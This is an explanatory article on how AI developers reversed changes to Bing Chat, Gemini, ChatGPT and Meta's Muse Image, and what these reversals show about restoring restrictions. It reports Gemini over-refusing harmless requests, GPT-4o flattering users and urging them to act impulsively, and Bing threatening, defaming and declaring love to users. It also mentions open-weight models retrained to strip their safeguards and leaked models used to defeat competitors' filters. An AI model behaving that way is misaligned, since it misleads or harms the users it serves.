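# Rapid rollbacks of AI model changes and whether they show that restrictions can be restored

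## What a rollback is, and what it would have to show

In a rollback, a developer withdraws a change it has already made to a product in public use, either by returning to an earlier state or by switching something off. Makers of AI chatbots have done this several times since 2023, usually within days or weeks, after a release embarrassed them. Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, and OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

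AI developers restrict what their models do and how people may use them. A developer may some day face strong pressure to loosen a restriction. A competitor might release a less guarded model, for example, or a government might want help in an emergency. If the developer does loosen it, do past rollbacks give any reason to think it can tighten the restriction again afterwards? The engineering part of the answer is fairly encouraging, at least for models that stay on servers the developer controls.

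### The layers of a hosted chatbot

ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are hosted models, meaning they run on their developers' servers. People reach them through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests. Each looks like a single chatbot to the user but is made of several parts, most of which the developer can change separately.

A model version is one saved set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes a new version for ChatGPT by taking a base model and training it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like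 the answer, among other things, and how much each one counts affects how the finished model behaves.

Some restrictions, such as a reluctance to help with weapons, are trained into a model's weights, so adding a new one means retraining. Going back to an old one is much faster if the developer kept the earlier weights, because it only has to send users' requests to them again. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this with ChatGPT in April 2025 because it was keeping the service stable. A rollback brings back the whole earlier version, so the developer regains all of its restrictions along with its faults, and loses whatever the newer version did better.

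The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. Because it is ordinary text, the developer can edit it in minutes and see the effect without retraining the model. The programmer Lucas Hansen made this point when explaining a sudden shift in the answers of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 16 April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure. The four days were spent identifying the line as the problem, since deleting it takes almost no time.

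Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the ones they flag. Many are small AI models called classifiers. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and when one of them flagged a request, an older model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, ran with some of those safeguards lifted. So a developer can remove or restore a filter without changing the model's weights. Building a better filter takes longer, though apparently not very long. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained in under three weeks that June, though it raised more false alarms on routine coding requests.

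Two further layers need no training. Feature switches turn a whole ability on or off while the rest of the product keeps running. Google used this method to turn off Gemini's pictures of people (Raghavan 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Usage caps limit how much anyone can ask for. Microsoft counted usage in "turns", each made up of a user's question and the reply, and cleared the conversation from the model's working memory when a session ended (*The new Bing & Edge*). In both layers the developer changes a setting, which can take effect within minutes or hours.

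*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which predates the episodes of 2025 and 2026, lists what a host can do after release. The options include caps, filters, session resets, blocking particular users, banning particular uses and shutting the model down altogether. A host can also exempt a list of approved customers, which makes tighter restrictions easier to bear. Filters matter here too because reinforcement learning from human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove its ability to produce them, as O'Brien and colleagues note in a footnote.

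Even suspending a model for everyone, the bluntest of these tools, works quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It began restoring general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Why open weights are different

All of this depends on the developer running the model. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download and run, and whoever holds a copy decides whether to use the layers above the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer loses these powers over a copy as soon as someone downloads it. The new holder can then retrain the model,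 remove its safety mechanisms and share the result without the developer knowing.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats that as a real barrier to casual misuse. But the same report finds no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies", since a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework for this reason.

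Publishing a model's weights therefore loosens restrictions in a way that nobody can undo, and successful rollbacks at hosted services don't show otherwise. A leak can also affect other companies' hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers using one company's powerful leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a competitor's hosted model, forcing the competitor to withdraw it. Restrictions can also be lost more slowly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic warned that distilling Fable 5 could lead to models with nearly the same ability but without the same safeguards. If a host later tightens its filters, that does not affect copies already trained on its model's outputs.

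### Faulty updates and relaxations

Suppose a company retrains its chatbot to give shorter answers, and the new version stops warning users about dangerous combinations of medicines. This is a faulty update, a change whose harmful effect the developer did not intend. Restoring the old version brings back the warnings, which the company wanted all along. The company loses only the shorter answers, which it can try for again later.

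A relaxation is a restriction that the developer deliberately loosens. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example. After a long period of safe use, "Company A" responds to customer requests by greatly raising the number of prompts they can send its model each hour. Software agents, which are programs that prompt the model repeatedly to pursue a goal, suddenly become practical, and start-ups sell them to the mass market. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Company A restores the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

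The second reversal may be technically easier, since it changes a number and leaves the weights alone, but it is much harder in every other way. Company A raised the limit because customers wanted it raised, and they presumably still do. Start-ups have built products that stop working properly once the limit returns. Harm from a faulty update also comes as a surprise, which is a good reason to change course. A company that relaxes a restriction has usually considered the harm beforehand and accepted some of it, so complaints of the kind it expected give it no new reason to reverse the decision unless the harm is worse than it anticipated.

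OpenAI's flattering update is a clear faulty update, because the company had not meant to produce that behaviour and its own published guidelines discouraged it. A clear relaxation is Anthropic's narrowing of the biology filters on Fable 5 in August 2026, which aimed to stop them catching harmless questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic had said at launch that the filters were too broad and that it hoped to narrow them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in testing the change cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A relaxation need not be a mistake. It matters for restoring restrictions because the developer wanted the looser state and would have to give it up.

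### Able, willing, and kept in place

"Restrictions can be restored" sounds like one claim and is really three, which can come apart.

One is that the developer can restore the restriction. For a hosted model, this mostly depends on which layer the restriction is in and whether the developer kept the old version. The developer also has to notice that a change has gone wrong, because otherwise it has no reason to undo it. When Anthropic started looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, neither its staff's own use of the product nor its tests at first reproduced the faults users described.

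A company that is able to withdraw a model may still be unwilling to. O'Brien and colleagues list the reasons it might hold back: damage to its reputation, lost revenue, legal exposure, and the fear that less careful competitors will overtake it. They also point to two early withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model as more customers build on it, which would make the early cases a poor guide to later ones.

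A small example from Claude Code shows that a company can be able to reverse a change well before it is willing to. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, to make it faster. This deliberately traded quality for speed and loosened no safeguard. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible, but most people left it unchanged, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. Reversing the change meant changing one setting, but Anthropic took a month to decide that it had been wrong, even though it had little to lose by admitting it.

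The last claim is that the developer keeps the restriction in place afterwards. This is easy to overlook because news coverage tends to end with the rollback. In the invented case, Company A lifts its hourly limit again after several months, once it has identified the culprits and added other safeguards, which is a good reason to lift it. A company might also lift a restored limit because customers kept complaining and journalists had stopped covering the story, and outsiders might have trouble telling the two cases apart for a while. Reimposing a limit within three days doesn't show whether it will still be there in three months.

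All three of the main cases involved hosted chatbots, so the companies' ability to restrict them was never much in doubt. Their starting points differ more than the word "rollback" suggests. Bing Chat's preview began with no limits on conversations, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, so Microsoft's cap was a new restriction rather than the return of an old one. Microsoft introduced the cap on 17 February 2023 (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023), and Google's pause came on 22 February 2024 (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

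| Case | What changed | What the developer did | Days to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Microsoft opened a preview with no limit on conversation length | Capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day | About 10, from the preview's launch on 7 February |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Google added image generation, including images of people | Switched off images of people | About 21 |
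| ChatGPT, April 2025 | OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users | Edited the system prompt, then returned to the earlier model version | 3 to start the return, about 4 to finish it |

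## Bing Chat, February 2023: a limit on conversation length

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft began giving people on a waitlist access to a new version of its search engine, Bing. It included a chatbot, running on an OpenAI model, that could search the web and answer follow-up questions. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) promised better search and more complete answers. Most early testers used the chatbot for roughly those purposes, but some had much longer conversations with it.

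A reporter for the Associated Press was chatting with Bing when the conversation turned to news coverage of its mistakes, and the chatbot became hostile. It compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours. Roose (2023) described in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* how the chatbot began calling itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development. It declared its love for Roose and insisted that Roose's marriage was unhappy.

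### Why Microsoft blamed length

Microsoft had already offered an explanation on 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside the tone the company had designed. Microsoft thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering. It also thought the model sometimes copied the user's tone, but expected few people to encounter this because it took a lot of prompting.

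The way Bing produced its replies makes the explanation about length plausible. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety measures, Bing sent the model each new message along with the recent conversation, the top search results and the system prompt. As a chat went on, the model therefore worked from more of it, including its own earlier replies. If those were already strange, they made a strange continuation more likely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the further a user teases a model down "a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

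Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, later gave the programmer Simon Willison a more specific account, which Willison (2023) quoted in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*. Parakhin said that if a user sent very rude or strange messages for several turns, the model could lose track of who had said what and begin predicting the user's next message instead of replying. If the user had been abusive, the predicted text would be abusive too.

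Bing could also go wrong in short conversations, as when it gave the Associated Press defensive replies after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought Microsoft was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone, since the chatbot could defame people and suggest that users harm others. He also pointed out that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering toxic replies out of ChatGPT, so Microsoft had an example to follow.

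### How the cap worked

On 17 February Microsoft limited each user to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing told the user to start a new topic. Clicking a broom icon started a new conversation without the history of the previous one.

Microsoft could limit conversation length without changing the model. This kind of language model doesn't retain the conversation between messages, so the surrounding software stores the history and resends it with each new message. That software can also count the exchanges, stop passing messages on when the count reaches five, and delete the history. The limit is a number in that software, and Microsoft changed it eight more times by June.

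Five turns is a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, so the cap prevented sessions that long. It was a crude measure because it applied regardless of topic, and someone working through a programming problem reached the limit at the same point as someone trying to provoke the chatbot. Microsoft judged that the cap would inconvenience few users, because the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The daily limit of 50 turns had less to do with the problem Microsoft described, since it still allowed ten full sessions, each starting from a blank history.

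On the same day, testers noticed that Bing would no longer discuss itself. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* listed this change alongside the two limits, but Microsoft's post about the cap did not mention it. On 22 February a Bloomberg reporter thanked the chatbot for being cheerful, and Bing offered follow-up questions to click on, including one asking how it felt about being a search engine. According to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* (2023), clicking it produced a stock message declining to continue the conversation. Asking to call the chatbot Sydney ended the chat. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported the stock refusal in response to "How are you?" and even "What is Bing Chat?"

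The topic restriction addressed a case that the length cap missed, since a user could ask about Bing's feelings in the first message. It also blocked many harmless questions, including at least one that Bing had suggested.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that the company had fixed the problem in 24 hours, partly by limiting the length of conversations. That is about right if counted from the publication of Roose's column, but his conversation with Bing took place three days before the cap. There had also been a much earlier warning. Microsoft had quietly tested the chatbot in India, and a user there described very similar behaviour in a public Microsoft support thread on 23 November 2022, 86 days before the cap. Willison guessed that nobody on the relevant teams saw the thread because it was too incomprehensible for anyone to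 pass up the chain. Microsoft imposed the cap quickly once it was paying attention, but it was slow to find out that Bing needed one.

### A new restriction

Bing had launched without a cap on conversation length, so the cap was a new restriction, but Microsoft had never really decided in favour of two-hour chats. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge*, a post of 21 February, that its internal testing would not typically find long and intricate sessions. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR much the same, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). He called the bad conversations a handful of examples among about a million testers.

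In this respect the case is closer to a faulty update than to the relaxation of a restriction. The limit was also easy to impose because few people could yet have come to depend on long conversations. The chatbot was ten days old and still had a waitlist, and Microsoft did not announce plans to let other developers build on it until May.

Users asked Microsoft to bring back longer conversations. Microsoft had said when it introduced the cap that it would look into raising it, and it raised it four days later.

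| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Days since cap began | Reason Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | 0 | Very long chats confused the model |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | 4 | Users wanted longer chats back |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | 7 | Increase already promised on 21 February |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | 15 | New prompt, which Parakhin had called a prerequisite |
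| 7 March | 8 | 120 | 18 | The limits seemed "to be holding up fine" |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 19 | Steady progress on quality |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | 24 | None |
| 26 March | 20 | 200 | 37 | Weekend trial, which Microsoft judged a success |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 104 | None beyond a general reference to feedback |

Both limits grew sixfold in 104 days. Most of the growth came early. The limits had quadrupled by 26 March, then took another 67 days to rise by a further 50%. The original limits of 5 and 50, which appeared in news stories about Microsoft restricting its chatbot, lasted four days.

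### Better engineering or user demand

Users' complaints drove the first increase. In its post of 21 February, Microsoft said that many testers wanted longer chats and that it intended to bring them back. It did not mention any technical improvement that had made them safer since the previous Friday. Demand continued, and on 5 March a user wrote on the company's own forum, Microsoft Tech Community (2023), that Bing should go back to having no restriction. When the session limit dropped from eight to six by mistake on 6 March, enough people contacted Parakhin that he apologised publicly the next day, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reported. By then Microsoft was treating a return to the tighter limit as a bug.

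There is also decent evidence of an engineering reason. Around 24 February Microsoft finished rolling out a tagging system, which marked each piece of text sent to the model as instructions, search results, user input and so on. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) explains that the old system sometimes mixed up what the user had said with what the chatbot had said. Parakhin had described the same confusion to Willison, so the change was aimed at a cause of the bad behaviour that Microsoft had identified. The tags were needed for a new system prompt, version 96, which Parakhin called a prerequisite for allowing more turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).

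The order of events fits. Version 96 went fully live on 28 February, and the session limit did not go above six until 4 March. If Microsoft had only wanted to quiet the complaints, it could have raised the limit straight away. The daily limit went up sooner, but it did little to prevent confusion. According to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), Parakhin remarked on 4 March that the daily limit was already high enough that only someone "scraping or something", which means collecting answers in bulk with a program, would run out.

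The evidence for the later increases is thinner. Mehdi explained the rise to 10 turns by saying that the engineers were "making steady progress with quality of experience", and Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* noted that he gave no specifics. His post announcing limits of 15 and 150, quoted by OnMSFT (2023), gave no reason. Microsoft tried limits of 20 and 200 for a weekend before settling on them. Michael Schechter, another vice president, then said everything looked to be working well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*. With so many testers, a weekend may have been enough to find a common problem, but it was a short time to find a rare one, and Microsoft itself considered the bad conversations rare.

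Roose's transcript gives a rough idea of what each limit would have allowed. With a cap of 5, the conversation would have ended just after Roose asked to see the chatbot's rules. The reply containing "I want to be alive" answered Roose's 16th message, so a cap of 15 would have prevented it but a cap of 20 would not. At 30 turns, Roose could also have reached the list of destructive acts the chatbot imagined committing, such as hacking into other websites and spreading misinformation. The declaration of love came after more than 40 messages, past even the June limit. This comparison considers only conversation length. By late March the same messages would have gone to a system with tags and a different prompt, which might well have given duller replies.

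Microsoft also loosened its restriction on topics. Version 96 made Bing refuse to reply for no apparent reason less often, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live* (2023). In early March Microsoft said it had changed behaviour that "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive. Another prompt, version 98, began rolling out on 5 April, and its second stage was meant to reduce "disengagements", in which Bing ended a conversation, according to OnMSFT (2023). Some loosening was clearly an improvement, since the original restriction had blocked "How are you?"

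The cap was still in place on 4 May, when Microsoft dropped the waitlist and opened the preview to everyone, citing strong adoption and feedback (Microsoft, 2023). Four weeks later it raised the limits to 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day. According to Microsoft's release notes, the new limit also applied to old conversations, so people who had run out of turns could resume them. In February, Microsoft had required that the history be cleared at the end of each session.

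By September the cap had more or less stopped restricting conversation. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," Parakhin wrote on 22 September, in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023). He described the cap as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new chat when the subject changed. Microsoft had kept a limit in place for seven months, nominally the one it introduced in February. A limit this loose may have been reasonable if the tags and prompts had dealt with the confusion, but it makes the cap a poor example of a developer keeping a restriction in place when people wanted it gone.

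## Gemini, February 2024: image generation of people switched off

Microsoft limited long conversations but kept them available, whereas Google removed an embarrassing feature a year later. On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini later that month. Users in most countries could generate images for free from English descriptions. The images came from a separate model, Imagen 2, and Google's *Bard's latest updates* mentions filters meant to avoid pictures of named people.

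On 21 February social media filled with Gemini's pictures of historical figures. Gemini drew the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. NBC Los Angeles reported that a request for a German soldier in 1943 produced a racially mixed group in German uniforms, and a request for a medieval British king produced a mixed set that included a woman. But according to Creative Collaboration's *Google still hasn't fixed Gemini's biased image generator* (2024), Gemini varied race inconsistently, mixing the races of a Roman legion but drawing Zulu warriors as stereotypically Black. Users also told Gizmodo and others that Gemini sometimes refused to draw white people on request but drew Black people without difficulty.

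Elon Musk called Gemini "racist", and the story quickly became political. The New York Post put the story on its cover, and House Republicans shared the cover online, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*.

Google first responded on 21 February by promising to fix the feature while leaving it running. It said that showing a wide range of people was generally good but was "missing the mark here", and that it was working on the problem immediately. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, said Google would keep aiming for variety when a request was open-ended, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the tool for historical subjects. By the next morning Google had paused images of people. Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash* noted that users could still make pictures of animals and other subjects. On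 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published Google's explanation.

### Too much variety and too much caution

Image generators often produced biased pictures of people. Brookings recounts that a 2023 Bloomberg analysis found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, mostly drew chief executives as white men and seldom drew women as doctors or judges. Training data explains much of this, because it contains more pictures of white people than of others and often shows everyone else in stereotyped ways. Developers, including Google, responded by steering their models towards showing a wider variety of people. Google also tuned Gemini to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people.

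Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical group. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan did not explain what "over time" meant. A model's weights don't change on their own, so Google had presumably made it more cautious through its own adjustments, either before or after launch.

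An experiment on other image generators shows how the missing exception can cause historical errors. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to draw the participants in real historical events, using 756 test cases. They used software to classify the faces by race or gender and compared the results with records drawn from Wikipedia. Adding a phrase that asked for diverse groups lowered historical accuracy by about 11% on average. DALL-E 3's accuracy on which racial groups were present fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%.

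Accuracy recovered when a language model first looked up who had taken part in the event and added those facts to the request. DALL-E 3 then scored about 69%, better than it had without any request for diversity. Checking the context before applying the rule adds a step for every picture. All the test cases were historical, so the study did not test whether this method would preserve variety in pictures of dog walkers. Wan and colleagues also wanted to test Gemini, but Google had switched the feature off.

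### What kind of reversal this was

Google applied one instruction too widely, and one of its safeguards blocked too many requests. Raghavan wrote that neither result was intended, so this was a faulty update rather than a change that Google made to loosen a safeguard and then regretted. Fixing the refusals meant making the model less cautious, so part of the repair would loosen a restriction.

The pause made Gemini more restrictive. It had been refusing some harmless requests for pictures of white people, and now it refused requests for pictures of anyone. In one sense this restored an earlier state, since the chatbot could not draw people in January either. But that was because it had no image feature at all, and Google had never had a rule against drawing people that it could restore.

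The case is therefore odd evidence about restoring restrictions. It shows that a very large company will withdraw a prominent feature within a day of admitting a problem, even though this is embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company would give up a looser rule that it had chosen on purpose and still wanted. Many of the loudest critics also objected to the tool's limits and wanted Google to remove some of them, so their pressure happened to favour a quick shutdown, but they were hardly demanding stricter safeguards.

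### Switching off and repairing

Switching off a capability requires little understanding of what went wrong. Gemini's pictures came from a separate model, so Google could presumably stop passing on requests that involved people and leave everything else alone. The software then only has to detect whether a request calls for a picture of a person, which is fairly simple. Mistakes in borderline cases matter little, because wrongly blocking a picture of a statue, for example, does little harm.

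Repairing the feature required much finer judgement than switching it off. Gemini had to show a range of people when asked for football players, historically accurate people when asked for German soldiers in 1943, and a white veterinarian when asked for one. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", according to Quartz. Removing the tuning would have brought back the old skew towards white faces and stereotypes. OpenAI could return to an earlier model version in April 2025, but Google had no earlier version of this feature to restore, so it had to build the one it wanted.

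Google underestimated the work involved. On 26 February, Hassabis hoped to have the feature back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to NBC Boston. In mid-May, when Google presented other Gemini features at its annual developer conference, a spokesperson confirmed that images of people were still off. Google announced their return on 28 August, 188 days after the pause.

Technical difficulty may not fully explain the delay. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail. After that, a second round of embarrassing pictures would have hurt Google more than a few extra months without the feature.

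Google had switched off part of an AI product before. In 2015 a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that the company's new Photos app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Google stopped the app from using the label. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the app still could not find gorillas eight years later. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that it also failed to find baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys. Apple's photo search was similarly limited, and returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

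Google Photos' block on searches for gorillas lasted far longer than Microsoft's cap on Bing, probably because few people search their photos for gorillas, and labelling Black people as gorillas again would be awful. Pictures of people are among the first things users want from an image generator, and Google promised to bring them back to Gemini in the same announcement that paused them. How long a feature stays off seems to depend a good deal on how much users miss it.

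Companies might also fail to notice this kind of fault before launch. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a flaw. A model that ignores relevant differences could therefore score well on such tests. They also tested ten models on 16,000 questions of their own, half of which called for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. They found that some standard methods of reducing bias can make models worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The study covered text models, but the difficulty is much the same as Google's.

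### What came back in August

The returning feature ran on a newer model, Imagen 3. Google planned to give everyone Imagen 3, but it brought back images of people for paying users first, and only in English, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*. Google's *New in Gemini* said the company would extend the feature gradually but gave no date for free users. Starting with paying users, a smaller group, limits the damage if the repair turns out to be incomplete.

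Google said it had made technical improvements, built better sets of test requests, carried out red-teaming and written clear product principles, much as Pichai had promised in February. It did not explain how Gemini now decided when to show a range of people, and did not mention historical pictures or wrongful refusals in the announcement. Outsiders could try the tool, but Google did not tell them how it had fixed either fault.

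Google did state other limits. Gemini would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The February launch had already included filters for named people and limits on violent and sexual content, so the rule on minors was the clearest addition to what Google had announced then. The feature therefore returned with slightly tighter stated limits, although Google had paused it partly because it was too restrictive.

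Google may not have kept its original aim of variety. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested a newer Google image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, with four requests such as "a person, photorealistic", generating 400 images from each. Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of the 1,600 people as white and none as Black or Asian. The software's racial labels are rough, and measurements of skin colour showed more variation. The test also used Google's API, which may not carry the instructions Google adds in the Gemini app, and it took place well over a year after the August return. Still, Krawczyk had said that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests, and this model mostly did not. A company can stop one kind of embarrassing picture by giving up the goal that led to it, and outsiders could not tell this from its announcement of a repair.

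### Meta removes a feature in July 2026

Meta used the same method more than two years later. On 7 July 2026 it released Muse Image, an image generator built into its Meta AI assistant. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a generated picture. Instagram switched this on by default for public accounts. Owners had to opt out if they objected, and they received no notice when someone used their face, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

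Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called Meta's feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to get people's consent before using their likenesses. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey for Reuters, reports that SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out, and that the actor Hannah Einbinder urged the same. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. On 10 July Axios reported that the policy had not changed. That afternoon, a little over three days after launch, Meta removed the feature but kept the rest of Muse Image available. In a note in *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta conceded that the feature had "missed the mark", the phrase Raghavan had used about Gemini.

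Meta had designed the feature to let users use strangers' faces, so the company was reversing a choice, not fixing a bug. That makes the case more relevant than Gemini to a restriction that a developer loosens on purpose. Meta could have kept the feature and asked people to opt in, as its critics wanted, but it withdrew it entirely and did not promise to bring it back. It lost little by doing so, though, because the feature was three days old and was one of several ways to make pictures with the new model. Meta may also have had legal reasons, since the Indian government was planning to examine whether the tool complied with its rules on deepfakes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*.

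Meta's rollback was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow News that users could still "remix" other people's Instagram posts with AI, and that this was still on by default. Meta had also left up the images that people made while tagging was available. Switching off a feature stops new requests but doesn't remove what users have already made and shared.

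## ChatGPT, April 2025: returning to an earlier model version

Google spent six months repairing Gemini's images of people, partly because it had no earlier version of the feature to go back to. OpenAI did have an earlier version of its model in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot praise people and agree with almost anything they wrote. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against the users' interests.

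Some of the results were funny. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT called a user's joke business selling excrement on a stick genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Other results were more worrying. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI wrote that the updated model had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act impulsively, which it considered a safety concern.

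### How OpenAI made the update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the successful ones in a new version. The April changes included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but testing changes separately doesn't show how they will act together.

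The change that drew the most attention was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give to ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measured.

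An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal but only 0.4 on user ratings, because few people enjoy criticism. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score and the primary signal the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If user ratings make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. Above about 29%, training pushes the model towards flattery on similar questions. A modest change to the mixture can therefore produce a large change in behaviour.

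OpenAI's accounts of the cause differ a little. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) similarly reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that staff who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI blamed several changes in combination, but called this an early assessment. It had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

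These explanations are compatible, but they would lead to different repairs. If one signal counted for too much, OpenAI could reduce its weight. If several changes interacted, it would have to test them in combination, which is slow. It is also unclear how new training on the ratings was. On 29 April OpenAI described them as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but on 2 May it said the update had introduced them as an additional signal. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on them in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

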